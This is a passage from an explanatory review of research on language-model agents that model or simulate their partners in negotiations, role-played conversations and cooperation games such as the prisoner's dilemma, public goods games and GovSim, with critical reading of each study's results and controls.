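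Messages about moves, the best of these conditions, gained Cicero only 0.2 more supply centres (the territories that count as points) than random messages did, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9. Playing as France instead of Russia gained it 2.8. Cicero's success in these games evidently came from its planning rather than its messages. But copies of the same program may predict each other's moves well enough without talking, in which case messages would help less than they would with unfamiliar partners.

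### Planning a whole negotiation

Liu and colleagues' agent compares drafts of its next message. The agent in *A General Highly Accurate Online Planning Method Integrating Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead searches for a good sequence of conversational actions. It chooses each action from a short list, which has 11 options for a buyer in a price negotiation. A language model turns each action into a message and writes the partner's reply.

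Every action $a$ has a weight $\pi(a)$, and the agent picks it with probability

$$P(a)=\frac{e^{\pi(a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\pi(a')}}$$

The agent plays the conversation to the end, and the rollout scores 1 for success, minus 0.001 for each turn. The agent then adjusts its weights towards the best sequence found so far. For each step in that sequence, the chosen action's weight rises by $\alpha\,(1-P(a))$, where $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment, and every other action's weight falls in proportion to its own probability. An action that the agent picks 10% of the time therefore gains nine times as much weight as one that it picks 90% of the time.

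At level 1, the agent repeats this up to ten times. At level 2, it runs the whole level-1 search up to ten times, which can take 100 rollouts, though it stops early if it finds no improvement. Each action has the same weight in every situation, so the weights can capture that a tactic tends to work in this negotiation, but not a rule such as using that tactic only after the seller has refused.

Wang and colleagues tested the planner as a buyer on CraigslistBargain, a collection of price negotiations based on online adverts. The price score in the table is 1 if the buyer pays its own target price, and 0 if it pays the seller's or the negotiation fails. DPDP is an earlier planner that can use either a trained policy or a tree search.

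| Buyer | Negotiations with a deal | Average turns | Price score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 38% | 6.47 | 0.16 |
| DPDP, trained policy | 74% | 5.03 | 0.41 |
| DPDP, tree search | 97% | 2.78 | 0.27 |
| Nested rollouts, level 1 | 100% | 3.11 | 0.64 |
| Nested rollouts, level 2 | 100% | 2.61 | 0.52 |

Much of the improvement over the ordinary prompt comes from closing more deals. In successful negotiations, the ordinary buyer's price score is about 0.41, compared with 0.64 for the level-1 planner.

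The level-2 buyer, which searches deeper, reached deals sooner but paid more for them. This would be expected if the score rewards quick deals and ignores price, as the published formula does. Three human annotators who compared 50 of the negotiations found the level-1 buyer more reasonable and the level-2 buyer better at getting a deal. With other language models, the price score at level 2 was slightly higher in two cases and slightly lower in one, so the extra rollouts did not consistently improve the price. In emotional support and persuasion conversations, level 2 took about four times as long to run.

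These negotiations are also an unusually easy test of reply simulation. The planner and the simulated user ran on the same language models, so the planner was predicting its partner with a near copy of that partner. Liu and colleagues' tests are harder in this respect because Claude, Qwen and Llama had to predict Gemini. Even a model with 0.6 billion parameters using Wang and colleagues' planner closed 99% to 100% of its deals, at prices about as good as GPT-4o-mini's. A model that small is unlikely to be a skilled negotiator, so the result probably has more to do with how easily the simulated sellers agreed.

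## Does it help in open-ended conversation?

In a bargaining game, the final price or trade determines the payoffs. Most conversations have no such rule, so someone has to judge how well each party did. *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) provides 90 role-played scenarios for making such judgments, and several later studies have used them.

Each scenario gives two agents a shared situation and a private goal each. In one, a man is selling an antique chair for $100. The buyer's goal is to get it for $80, and the seller's is to sell it for $90. The agents also play characters with jobs, personalities and secrets. Characters who are friends know everything about each other except the secrets, while strangers know nothing about each other. Each scenario has five pairs of characters, which makes 450 tasks in total. The agents take turns speaking, gesturing or doing something physical, for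 up to 20 turns.

A model judge then reads the conversation and scores each agent on seven scales. The goal score, from 0 to 10, measures how far the agent achieved its private goal. The other scales include relationship (−5 to 5) and knowledge (0 to 10), which measures whether the agent learned anything new and important. If the judge can be trusted, an agent's goal score is a proxy for its own payoff, and the average of the two agents' goal scores is a proxy for their joint payoff. Many studies use only a hard subset of 14 scenarios, on which GPT-4 did worse than people.

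### One draft, one forecast and one revision

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Social World Models*, tested a method called Foresee and Act on the hard subset. At each turn, the agent drafts one message or action. A second model, the "social world model", predicts the situation that would follow, including what each party would think and what the partner might do next. The agent then reads this forecast and revises its draft to better achieve its own goal.

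The forecast depends on the draft, so this method goes beyond predict-then-act. But the agent never compares simulated replies to several drafts, and it sends the revised message without simulating a reply to it, so the procedure won't detect a revision that is worse than the draft. The procedure also doesn't specify how the model should use the forecast.

The experiment used 100 episodes, always with GPT-4o as the partner. Four models (o3, o1, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick) served as the agent, as the world model or as both. Most pairings raised the goal score, by up to 18%, but some left it about the same or lowered it.

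A model didn't have to be good at these conversations to make useful forecasts. GPT-4.1 scored 6.04 as an agent and Llama 4 only 4.52, but their scores as world models were almost the same (6.34 and 6.36). Llama 4 also sometimes failed to benefit from forecasts that helped other agents. Zhou and colleagues found a similar result when models answered questions about who believes what in a story. o1 got 83.5% of these questions right on its own and 94.3% when o3-mini first listed what each character saw and did, even though o3-mini was worse at answering the questions.

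In a further test, with o1 as the agent and o3 as the world model, the goal score rose in both cooperative and competitive scenarios, but more in the competitive ones. This may be because partners with compatible goals tend to say what they want, so forecasting their replies adds less. Agents may also already score so highly in cooperative scenarios that they have little room to improve. In a competitive scenario, a higher goal score for the agent may mean a lower one for its partner.

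It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the forecast, because the only comparison was with the same agent acting without a world model. Foresee and Act also gives the agent a second attempt at every message and reminds it to pursue its goal. To separate these effects, the researchers could have had the agent revise its draft without a forecast, or with a forecast from a different conversation. They also didn't test a baseline that used the same amount of compute, although the method needs three model calls per turn instead of one.

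The conversation results have no confidence intervals either. If goal scores have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, which is plausible on a scale from 0 to 10, a difference of up to 0.7 points between two averages of 100 episodes could easily be chance. An 18% gain on a score of 5 would be 0.9 points, which is above that threshold. But 18% is the largest gain in a grid of pairings, and the largest of many noisy results tends to overstate the real effect.

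### Simulation as a source of training data

Hwang and colleagues' ToMAgent uses simulation only in training. It learns from the mental-state notes and messages that led to high average goal scores for the two parties. The simulation has access to both parties' private goals, access that a real participant wouldn't have.

In the main test, each agent talked to a copy of itself. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, on the hard subset. The last column is the mean of the other three, not a goal score.

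| Version | Relationship | Knowledge | Goal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.58 | 4.21 | 5.26 | 3.35 |
| Prompted to write mental states | 2.17 | 4.51 | 5.86 | 4.18 |
| Trained on messages only | 1.36 | 4.43 | 5.70 | 3.83 |
| Trained on mental states only | 2.40 | 4.33 | 6.30 | 4.34 |
| Trained on both (ToMAgent) | 2.33 | 4.78 | 6.32 | 4.48 |

The first two versions use the same untrained model, but the second writes a note about mental states before each message. Without any simulation, the note raised the average by 0.83, nearly three-quarters of the total improvement. Almost two-thirds of that gain came from better relationship scores. The gain may not all come from modelling the partner, since about 22% of the mental states in these notes were the agent's own.

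When the model was trained only on successful messages and wrote no notes, its average score rose by 0.48, less than with the prompt alone. Training only on mental states tests whether the model can learn to write more useful notes. The resulting model scored 0.16 higher on average and 0.44 higher on goals than the prompted version, which also writes notes. Adding messages to this training raised the average by another 0.14, but goals by only 0.02. The 0.14 gain came from the knowledge score, which varied quite a lot between repeated runs.

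ToMAgent's average lead of 0.30 over the prompted version is therefore the part that might come from simulation. Extra text probably doesn't explain this lead, because both versions wrote about the same amount. But some of the lead may come from fine-tuning in general. To find out, the researchers would have needed to train another version on notes and messages chosen at random or by a judge that saw no simulated turns.

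The lead also depends on which model is judging. GPT-5-mini gave the scores in the table. Averaged over four model judges, ToMAgent's lead over the prompted version shrinks to 0.13, and the version trained only on mental states scores highest. The evidence for training is stronger with Llama 3.1 8B, whose average rose from 2.58 to 3.15 with the prompt and to 4.10 with the full training. Qwen2.5-3B also gained more from the training than from the prompt.

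Training seems to have changed how the agents handled long conversations. When Hwang and colleagues raised the turn limit from 5 to 20, the ordinary model's goal score fell, probably because it kept repeating the same argument. The prompted version's score began to fall after 15 turns, but ToMAgent's continued to improve. In successful conversations, ToMAgent more often compromised, accommodated its partner or proposed a solution, while the ordinary model relied on building rapport and repeating its request.

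### ToMAgent with other partners

The average score of two copies of ToMAgent doesn't show how the training affects an agent whose partner lacks it. Hwang and colleagues therefore also paired ToMAgent and the prompted version each with ordinary Qwen models of four sizes. The table shows how goal scores changed when ToMAgent replaced the prompted version. The partner's change is approximate, calculated from the published scores for the agent and for the pair.

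| Agent | Partner | Change in agent's goal score | Change in partner's goal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 3B | +0.16 | +0.22 |
| 3B | 7B | −0.40 | +0.34 |
| 3B | 14B | +0.06 | +0.44 |
| 3B | 32B | −0.15 | +0.39 |
| 7B | 3B | +0.55 | +0.03 |
| 7B | 7B | −0.01 | +0.29 |
| 7B | 14B | +0.15 | −0.09 |
| 7B | 32B | +0.37 | −0.31 |

The pair's average rose in seven of the eight cases, which supports Hwang and colleagues' claim that the training improves combined results. But most of the benefit of training the 3B agent went to its partner. The agent's own goal score fell from 4.35 to 3.95 with the 7B partner and from 3.63 to 3.48 with the 32B one. The 7B agent got more of the benefit itself, though with the 32B partner most of its gain was offset by a drop in the partner's score. Many of the smaller changes may be noise, since goal scores in repeated runs had a standard deviation of about 0.13.

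An agent that learns from examples with a high average for both parties may well learn to give way when that helps its partner more than it hurts the agent. This could explain the 3B results, but the 7B results suggest that the same training doesn't always have this effect.

In all eight pairings, the partner also achieved more of its goal than the agent did, whether the agent was ToMAgent or the prompted version. For example, the 7B ToMAgent scored 4.14 with the 32B partner, which scored about 7.6. Perhaps agents that think about a partner's feelings accommodate that partner too readily, as Cosentino and colleagues' car sellers did. The test didn't include an ordinary agent in the same role, which would have been a useful comparison.

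### Training with and without look-ahead

In *Preference Tree Optimization*, Baruch, Butman and colleagues (2026) selected training examples both with and without simulated replies, a comparison missing from the ToMAgent study. Their agent practised motivational interviewing, a form of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change a habit. Llama-2-7B played the counsellor, and GPT-3.5 played 96 patients who smoked or were obese and who varied in how cooperative they were.

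At each turn, the counsellor drafts several replies. In the look-ahead version, a program simulates five messages after each draft, three from the patient and two from the counsellor. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, scores each simulated conversation. Without look-ahead, it scores the conversation up to and including the draft. The program records the best and worst drafts as a pair and continues the conversation with the best one.

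Baruch and colleagues then trained the counsellor with direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred drafts more likely relative to the rejected ones. They repeated the whole process seven times for each version and tested the counsellor on 96 conversations after each cycle.

The final score averages two questionnaires, one about the patient's satisfaction with the session and one about the working relationship. The untrained model scored 3.45, the best trained model without look-ahead scored 3.78, and the best with look-ahead scored 3.98. So about 60% of the improvement was possible without simulating any replies. The difference between the two trained models, 0.21, was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), but their difference on the working-relationship questionnaire alone, 0.19, was significant (p = 0.03).

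The look-ahead version scored higher after each of the seven cycles, which makes its advantage more convincing than a single comparison would. However, each version went through only one series of cycles, and each cycle started from the model the previous one produced, so a lucky start could have affected all the later results. The look-ahead version also used more computation to produce its training data. A fairer comparison would let the other version use the same amount of computation to generate extra drafts.

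Another problem is that GPT-3.5 was both patient and judge, in training and in the test, so the counsellor may have learned to suit this particular model. Baruch and colleagues acknowledge this risk with automated judges and mention that human assessments agreed moderately with the judge's scores. But a counsellor also scores higher on the questionnaire about the working relationship if it shares its own feelings and takes charge of the conversation. It isn't obvious that either is good practice in a patient-centred method.

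ToMAgent and this counsellor simulate only during training, so they need much less computation to run than agents that simulate at every turn. ToMAgent wrote only about 23% more text than the ordinary Qwen models, whereas Liu and colleagues' bargaining agent used several times as many tokens as direct play. Developers can also use a stronger model as the partner in training. Hwang and colleagues used a 14-billion-parameter partner even when training a 3-billion-parameter model.

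The disadvantage is that such agents can't check a message against a new partner. An agent that simulates replies during the conversation can, but its partner model has to learn about that partner from the conversation so far. Foresee and Act also shows that even a useful forecast doesn't help every agent. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Hwang and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same model, so their results don't show which is better.

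### Conversations in which each agent knows something different

Cooperation often requires people to share information with some colleagues and keep it from others. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the SOTOPIA environment to test this in groups of three to five agents. Agents can post messages to everyone or send them privately. In one of the 160 workplace scenarios, a manager, a human-resources officer and a finance officer are planning layoffs. The human-resources officer knows the earliest date the rules allow, which the manager has to find out, but must not reveal that a particular employee is on protected leave.

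A model judge scores whether the agents share what they should, ask the right colleague for what they need, get the information quickly and avoid serious leaks. The overall score is the geometric mean of these four measures, so an agent that shares well but never asks for anything scores low.

YS and colleagues tested whether modelling the other agents helps, using two methods. ToM-Coach makes a separate model call before every turn to write a new note about what each partner knows, wants and thinks of the agent. ToM-Belief keeps a record of the same things and updates it with each new message. Neither method simulates replies to candidate messages, so the experiment doesn't test whether simulating replies helps.

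Both methods raised the overall score of all six models. GPT-5 with ToM-Coach scored highest, at 0.62 out of 1, compared with 0.53 with an ordinary prompt. GPT-4o gained much more, rising from 0.15 to 0.40 with ToM-Belief.

The study also has a better control than the other conversation experiments. The researchers gave GPT-4o a "self-focused" record of the agent's own plans instead of its colleagues' beliefs, with the same structure, token budget and update schedule as ToM-Belief.

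| Record kept by GPT-4o | Sharing | Asking | Speed | Serious leaks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.438 | 0.153 | 0.159 | 0.092 | 0.153 |
| Own plans | 0.472 | 0.332 | 0.315 | 0.071 | 0.329 |
| Colleagues' beliefs | 0.542 | 0.274 | 0.447 | 0.027 | 0.402 |

About 70% of the improvement came from keeping an organised record, even though it covered only the agent's own plans. Recording colleagues' beliefs instead raised the overall score from 0.329 to 0.402, which is good evidence that modelling partners helps in its own right. It helped most with sharing, speed and keeping secrets, which require an agent to know what the others already know. Agents that recorded their own plans were better at asking for missing information.

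This control used only GPT-4o, one of the models that gained most from ToM-Belief. The effect may be much smaller with a stronger model. GPT-5 scored 0.605 with ToM-Belief and 0.592 with a checklist that had it review its progress and check each message for leaks, but not model its colleagues. It leaked less with the checklist (0.038) than with ToM-Coach (0.055) or ToM-Belief (0.076).

Every model was worst at asking for information. In about 80% of the failures, the agent never asked for the missing fact, rather than asking the wrong colleague or using the wrong channel. Conversations lasted about 18 rounds on average, but most of the useful exchanges happened in the first four. After that, the agents mostly repeated themselves.

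Simulating replies might help an agent here if it predicted which questions would get useful answers. But a manager who doesn't know the earliest layoff date can't learn it from a simulated human-resources officer, because the partner model doesn't contain the date either and would have to invent one. The agent would need to use the simulation to predict that the real officer can supply a date, without treating the invented date as a fact.

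## Does it make agents more cooperative, or only better at getting what they want?

In many of the tests so far, the move that was best for the agent also helped its partner. To find out whether modelling a partner makes an agent more willing to cooperate, we need games in which the agent gives something up by cooperating. Several studies have used such games, but none of those below tested reply simulation. They had the model make a forecast, write notes on what its partner wanted, or reason for longer.

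### Small models in the prisoner's dilemma

Gunal, Lin and Bouneffouf, in *Theory of Mind in Prisoner's Dilemma with Small LLMs*, ran tournaments for models with about 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each game lasted ten rounds with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the instructions told the models to maximise their own points over the whole game. One prompt asked only for a move, while the theory-of-mind prompt also asked what the other player would do next.

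The three smallest models played each other and seven simple programs, such as one that always cooperates and one that plays tit-for-tat. The three larger models played only the programs, so their point totals are lower.

| Model | Cooperation, ordinary prompt | Cooperation, theory-of-mind prompt | Points, ordinary prompt | Points, theory-of-mind prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 35.9% | 7.8% | 2,421 | 2,210 |
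| Qwen 3B | 66.2% | 48.5% | 2,555 | 2,058 |
| Falcon 3B | 90.3% | 0.0% | 2,081 | 2,228 |
| Llama 8B | 57.7% | 54.3% | 862 | 889 |
| Qwen 7B | 68.9% | 73.7% | 841 | 686 |
| Falcon 7B | 51.4% | 57.4% | 882 | 875 |

Gunal and colleagues conclude that models often become more selfish and distrustful when they have to consider the other player. That is true of the three smallest models, but two of the larger ones cooperated more. Of those three, only Falcon gained points, by defecting in every round. The ten players in that tournament together earned about 14% less than with the ordinary prompt, and the program that always cooperates lost 441 points.

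The forecasts probably did not cause these changes. The prompt required the models to write their own move before their prediction, without any reasoning. A language model writes its answer in order, so the written prediction came too late to inform the move. Only the theory-of-mind prompt called the other player an "opponent", which may have made the game seem more competitive. But its example answer showed both players cooperating, which could have had the opposite effect.

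Qwen 3B predicted 81% of moves correctly, more than any other model, but scored the fewest points of the three smallest models. Llama 3B predicted defection 97% of the time and was right in 68% of rounds. The other players defected in about 67% of its rounds, so always predicting defection would have been right about as often. Falcon 3B predicted cooperation in a third of rounds and defected in every one of those rounds.

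The larger models give clearer results because the programs they played did not change between tournaments. With the theory-of-mind prompt, Llama 8B always kept up mutual cooperation but never cooperated in the round after its partner defected. This is close to the grim strategy, and Llama 8B earned a few more points with it while cooperating almost as often as before. Qwen 7B became more forgiving. After it cooperated and its partner defected, it cooperated again 95% of the time, up from 59%. Its score fell by 18%, and its higher cooperation rate mostly meant that it let defectors take advantage of it.

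### Splitting ten dollars

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, used a version with ten dollars and up to five rounds. After a rejection, the proposer could make another offer, but if the responder rejected the fifth offer, neither got anything. Every deal was worth ten dollars, so the joint payoff depended only on whether the two agreed.

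Each agent had instructions to be greedy, fair or selfless. It also used one of five ways of reasoning: answering at once, thinking step by step, or writing notes on the beliefs, desires and intentions of itself, the other player or both. Six models played ten games in each combination, for a total of 2,700.

Averaged over the published results, agents reached a deal in about 81% of games when they answered at once, about 95% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and 90% to 92% with the three kinds of notes about the other player. The pair earned an average of about $8.10 per game without reasoning, $9.50 with ordinary reasoning and $9.10 with notes. Thinking about the other player helped compared with not reasoning at all, but ordinary reasoning helped at least as much.

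Yadav and colleagues report that theory of mind brought the agents closer to human norms, but that doesn't necessarily mean the agents became more generous. They expected a greedy proposer to keep at least seven dollars, a fair one five and a selfless one at most three, and measured each agent's distance from the range for its type. By this measure, a greedy agent that offers an even split does worse than one that keeps seven dollars.

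The effects were also small. Compared with step-by-step reasoning, notes on the other player brought opening offers about 16 cents closer to the norm, but answering immediately brought them 14 cents closer. For accepted offers, both kinds of notes together reduced the gap from the norm by 25 cents, while notes on the other player alone reduced it by only 3 cents. The main analysis treats repeated games with the same setup as independent. When Yadav and colleagues accounted for the similarity between these games, most effects of the reasoning method did not hold up.

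The agents' instructions affected the kind of offer they made much more. Greedy proposers chose a greedy opening strategy in 896 of 899 games, and selfless proposers chose a generous one in 740 of 899.

A 2026 revision of the paper adds a smaller test of four newer models, again with ten games per combination. It compares answering at once with writing both kinds of notes first. For GPT-5.4 nano, the weakest of the four, the notes raised the number of deals from 38 to 47 out of 60. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 reached a deal in nearly every game with or without the notes.

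The notes could also change how the money was divided. When a greedy copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro made offers to a selfless one, the notes cut the greedy copy's average share from 85% to 55%. The "selfless" responder probably held out for a better offer, since the opening offers were still within the greedy range and the average game lasted 3.7 rounds instead of 1.4. Both agents received the theory-of-mind prompt, so a more equal split could come from one side bargaining harder rather than the other becoming more generous. In the same pairing, Claude Opus 4.8 kept about 90% with or without the notes.

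### Do models that reason more give less?

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) studies a public goods game, a social dilemma with more than two players. Each of four players has 100 points and either keeps them or puts them all into a shared pot. The pot doubles, and all four players share it equally. A player who contributes therefore gets 50 points back and gives each of the others 50.

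GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly, but in only 33% when it first wrote out 15 steps of reasoning. Asking it to reconsider its first answer had a similar effect. Li and Shirado then compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They ran 100 trials of each game per model. One of the games was the dictator game, in which a player decides how much of its money to give away.

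| Ordinary model → reasoning version | Share given in dictator game | Cooperation in prisoner's dilemma | Contributions in public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 50% → 42% | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47% → 30% | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 49% → 28% | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 41% → 32% | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

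The reasoning versions gave less in every game, although Claude hardly changed in two of them and DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated even without extended reasoning.

Reasoning models gave less even in the dictator game, where the other player has no move to make and there is no reply to predict. Something other than simulating replies must be reducing their generosity, at least in that game. This is a good reason to doubt that simulating a partner's replies must also make agents less generous.

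Reasoning may change what the model is trying to achieve. The prompts didn't set a goal, so the models had to supply one. Li and Shirado describe one case in which GPT-4o compared the outcomes of contributing its points and keeping them, and ended by reasoning about how to ensure its self-interest. If a model aims to maximise its own points in a one-shot game like this, keeping them is the best choice whatever it expects the others to do.

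In a repeated version, groups of four played ten rounds. Groups of only GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, compared with 740 for groups of only o1. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by contributing less, but total earnings fell as the number of o1 players rose. Over time, GPT-4o contributed less when it played with o1, and o1 contributed more when it played with GPT-4o. Li and Shirado deliberately did not tell the models that there would be more rounds, so the models had little reason at the start to consider how the others might respond later.

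Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, also found that reasoning models contributed less. Seven agents, all copies of the same model, played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent had 20 tokens to keep or contribute, and the game multiplied contributions by 1.6 before sharing them out. The agents also chose each round between a group without sanctions and one whose members received another 20 tokens, which they could keep or spend on rewarding and punishing each other.

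The four ordinary models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, and the reasoning models between 5.4 and 12.6. o1-mini had the lowest average and contributed five tokens or fewer in 69% of its decisions. As before, the prompt did not give the models a goal.

But in one comparison within this study, o3-mini contributed more as the researchers raised its reasoning effort across three levels.

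| Reasoning effort of o3-mini | Average contribution | Average payoff per round | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.28 | 43.71 | 0.22 |
| Medium | 11.07 | 41.47 | 0.71 |
| High | 12.57 | 36.95 | 0.88 |

Payoffs fell even though contributions rose. At high effort, the agents earned less than the 40 tokens each would have had if nobody had contributed or sanctioned anyone. The likely reason is punishment, because each token spent on it removes three more from the target and the group loses four, whereas a token spent on a reward goes to another agent. The high-effort result comes from a single run and may not be reliable. Still, the table shows why experimenters should measure joint payoffs as well as contributions.

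Both studies test reasoning in general, in which a model can settle on a goal as it goes along. Instead, an agent that simulates replies chooses between its drafts using a score that its developer has set.

The games also gave the agents little opportunity to benefit from foresight. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' study, the agents couldn't talk, and their identifiers changed every round, so none of them could learn how a particular player responded to being treated well. A better test would have a model play a repeated dilemma with the same partner, and compare how it plays after reasoning about the partner's replies with how it plays after reasoning for equally long about something else.

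### What if everyone did the same?

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation with a longer horizon. In one scenario, five agents share a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Each month, they privately decide how much to catch, see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If fewer than five tons are left, the fishery collapses.

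When the lake is full, the agents can catch 50 tons a month in total, or 10 each, without reducing the stock. Few models managed this. Across this scenario and two similar ones, GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for all 12 months in 53% of runs. Many other models exhausted it within a month or two.

Models that were better at forming beliefs about other agents made the resource last longer, with a correlation of 0.83. This is weak evidence that theory of mind made the difference, because stronger models are probably better at both. Piatti and colleagues attribute most of the failures to the agents' inability to work out how their actions would affect the group in the long term.

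Piatti and colleagues therefore tried a prompt based on universalisation, the moral principle of asking "what if everybody did this?" before acting. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) gives the prompt's wording, which tells the agent that if everyone takes more than a certain amount, the shared resource will shrink next month. Piatti and colleagues report that agents with this prompt made the resource last significantly longer.

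This is different from predicting a partner. Suppose the lake is full and an agent correctly predicts that the other four will take 10 tons each. It considers taking 20.

| How the agent reasons | What it expects after taking 20 tons | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the others for one month | 60 tons caught, and the lake recovers to 80 | Taking 20 looks safe |
| Predicts the others for many months | The lake stays at 80 only if the agent then catches nothing | Taking 20 is a bad trade |
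| Imagines everyone doing the same | 100 tons caught, and the fishery collapses | Taking 20 is wrong |

The long forecast discourages even a selfish agent from overfishing, because the other four will keep taking 40 tons a month and the remaining 40 will only just grow back to 80. The universalising agent reaches the same answer without predicting what anyone else will do, so its method is useful for a model that is bad at long forecasts.

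But the universalising agent gives the same answer whatever the others are doing. If they take 15 tons each, the lake will shrink to 60 even if the agent takes only 10. With a good partner model, the agent could spot this problem and raise it in the monthly discussion. In GovSim, when the researchers gave a group of four GPT-4o agents one newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit, the share of runs that lasted 12 months fell from 53% to 33%.

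The universalisation prompt also states the sustainable limit, so the agent doesn't have to calculate it. To find out whether the moral question matters, researchers would need to compare this prompt with one that states the same limit but doesn't mention everyone acting the same way.

The GovSim results, like most of those above, come from models that are several generations old, so current models may behave quite differently. Researchers still use the simulation. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) uses a GovSim commons to study self-governance, and cites other 2026 work on elected leaders and reputation as ways to sustain cooperation.

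### When foresight should lead to cooperation

Whether an accurate forecast leads to cooperation should depend on the agent's goal, how far ahead it looks and how its partner behaves. The table applies the earlier analysis to dilemmas with the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| Agent's goal | How far it looks | Partner | Expected choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | The current move | Any | Defect |
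| Own payoff | Far enough to include the partner's response | Rewards cooperation and punishes defection | Cooperate |
| Own payoff | Any distance | Always cooperates | Defect and exploit the partner |
| Joint payoff | Any distance | Always defects | Cooperate and be exploited |
| Own payoff plus concern for fellow cooperators | Several rounds | Some cooperate and some defect | Cooperate selectively |

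The last goal resembles that of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' Bayesian Reciprocator. This goal is probably the most useful of the three for an agent that will meet strangers, but its success depends on the agent recognising who is cooperating.

Results from other settings broadly fit this pattern. For example, Foresee and Act produced larger gains in competitive conversations, and the joint payoff in Liu and colleagues' resource exchange was higher when both agents simulated replies.

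The language models in the prisoner's dilemma tournaments exploited their partners less than the table would suggest. Their goal was to maximise their own points, but with the theory-of-mind prompt, four of the six never defected after a round of mutual cooperation. Against the program that always cooperates, defecting would have earned them 5 points a round instead of 3. They may have predicted retaliation or just been inclined to keep cooperating.

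Better foresight could make an agent less likely to cooperate if its only goal is to earn points. Such an agent may cooperate to be safe when it is unsure how its partner will respond. If simulation then shows that the partner never retaliates, the agent has a reason to defect.

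## How accurate are the simulated replies, and do agents act on them?

Simulation can improve an agent's choices only if the simulated partner responds much as the real one would and the agent acts on what the simulation shows. Most of the experiments above measured only the final result, so when an agent did badly, it is hard to tell whether the simulation was inaccurate or the agent failed to act on it. A few studies examine the two separately.

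### One model writing both sides

The simplest way to simulate a conversation is to have a single model write all of it. *Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared this "script" mode with two modes that used separate agents, in the 90 SOTOPIA scenarios. In script mode, the model knew both characters' goals and secrets and wrote the entire conversation at once. In "agents" mode, each character had its own copy of the model, which knew only that character's private information. In "mindreaders" mode, each agent also saw the other's goals and secrets.

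The researchers ran 450 conversations per mode with GPT-3.5 and another 450 per mode with Mixtral 8x7B, using GPT-4 as the judge. Average goal scores, shown only in a chart, were significantly higher for scripts and mindreaders than for agents with private information.

The reason scripts do better depends on the scenario. In a cooperative task where two people compare lists of friends to find one in common, the mindreaders did about as well as the scripts, so the advantage of a script seems to come from knowing both lists. In price negotiations, the mindreaders did significantly worse than the scripts, even though they also knew both sides' target prices. The scripted characters always reached a deal, whereas separate agents tended to leave when agreement looked unlikely. A single writer can make either character give in, but a negotiator can't make a real partner do so.

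An agent that simulates replies can go wrong in the same way. If it writes both parts in one stretch of reasoning, as in Liu and colleagues' single-chain simulation, the imagined buyer may react to a production cost that the real buyer has never seen, or accept an offer because the reasoning is already moving toward a deal. The agent would then overestimate how often its offers succeed. A separate partner model can't react to the agent's private information if its prompt leaves that information out. It still has to guess the buyer's private information, such as the budget, from how the buyer behaves.

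Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 1,252 scripted conversations from new scenarios, but it improved only a little when it went back to playing one character with private information. This may be because scripted characters rarely need to find out what the other wants. Both models in the study are old, but the newer models in YS and colleagues' workplace scenarios were also weakest at asking for missing information.

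### Simulating a copy of itself

The partner model usually runs on the same language model as the agent. If the real partner does too, the simulation can be accurate even if the agent has learned nothing about that partner. For example, a model that tends to accept any offer of at least 40% of the money will tend to accept such offers when it simulates the partner. This forecast is right from the first round if the partner is a copy of the model, but if the partner insists on half, it is wrong until the agent has seen enough refusals to correct it.

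Liu and colleagues call this "self-modeling bias." In most of their tests, the same language model ran the agent and simulated its partner. As a precaution, when Gemini 2.5 Flash bargained with a copy of itself, they used a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to simulate the partner. The two Gemini models may still behave alike in many ways, and Liu and colleagues didn't measure the size of the bias. Researchers could measure it by giving one model the same amount of history about a copy of itself and about several unrelated models, then comparing how well it predicts each.

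### Learning from a wrong prediction

An agent can also correct its partner model during a conversation. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *ToM-agent*, do this with a method they call counterfactual reflection:

1. The agent writes down several possible combinations of the partner's beliefs, desires and intentions, with its confidence in each.
2. It uses the combination it trusts most to predict the partner's next message.
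3. When the real message arrives, the agent scores how similar it is to the prediction, from 0 to 1.
4. It then asks what the partner would have said if its beliefs about the partner were wrong, writes that reply, and compares it with the real one too.
5. Depending on the result, it keeps its beliefs about the partner or revises them, along with its confidence.

Suppose an agent invites a colleague to a party. It thinks he is probably busy that evening but might dislike parties. It predicts that he will suggest another day, as a busy colleague probably would. He replies instead that parties aren't really his thing. The agent's prediction scores low against this reply, while the reply it would expect from someone who dislikes parties scores higher, so the agent gives more weight to the explanation that he dislikes parties.

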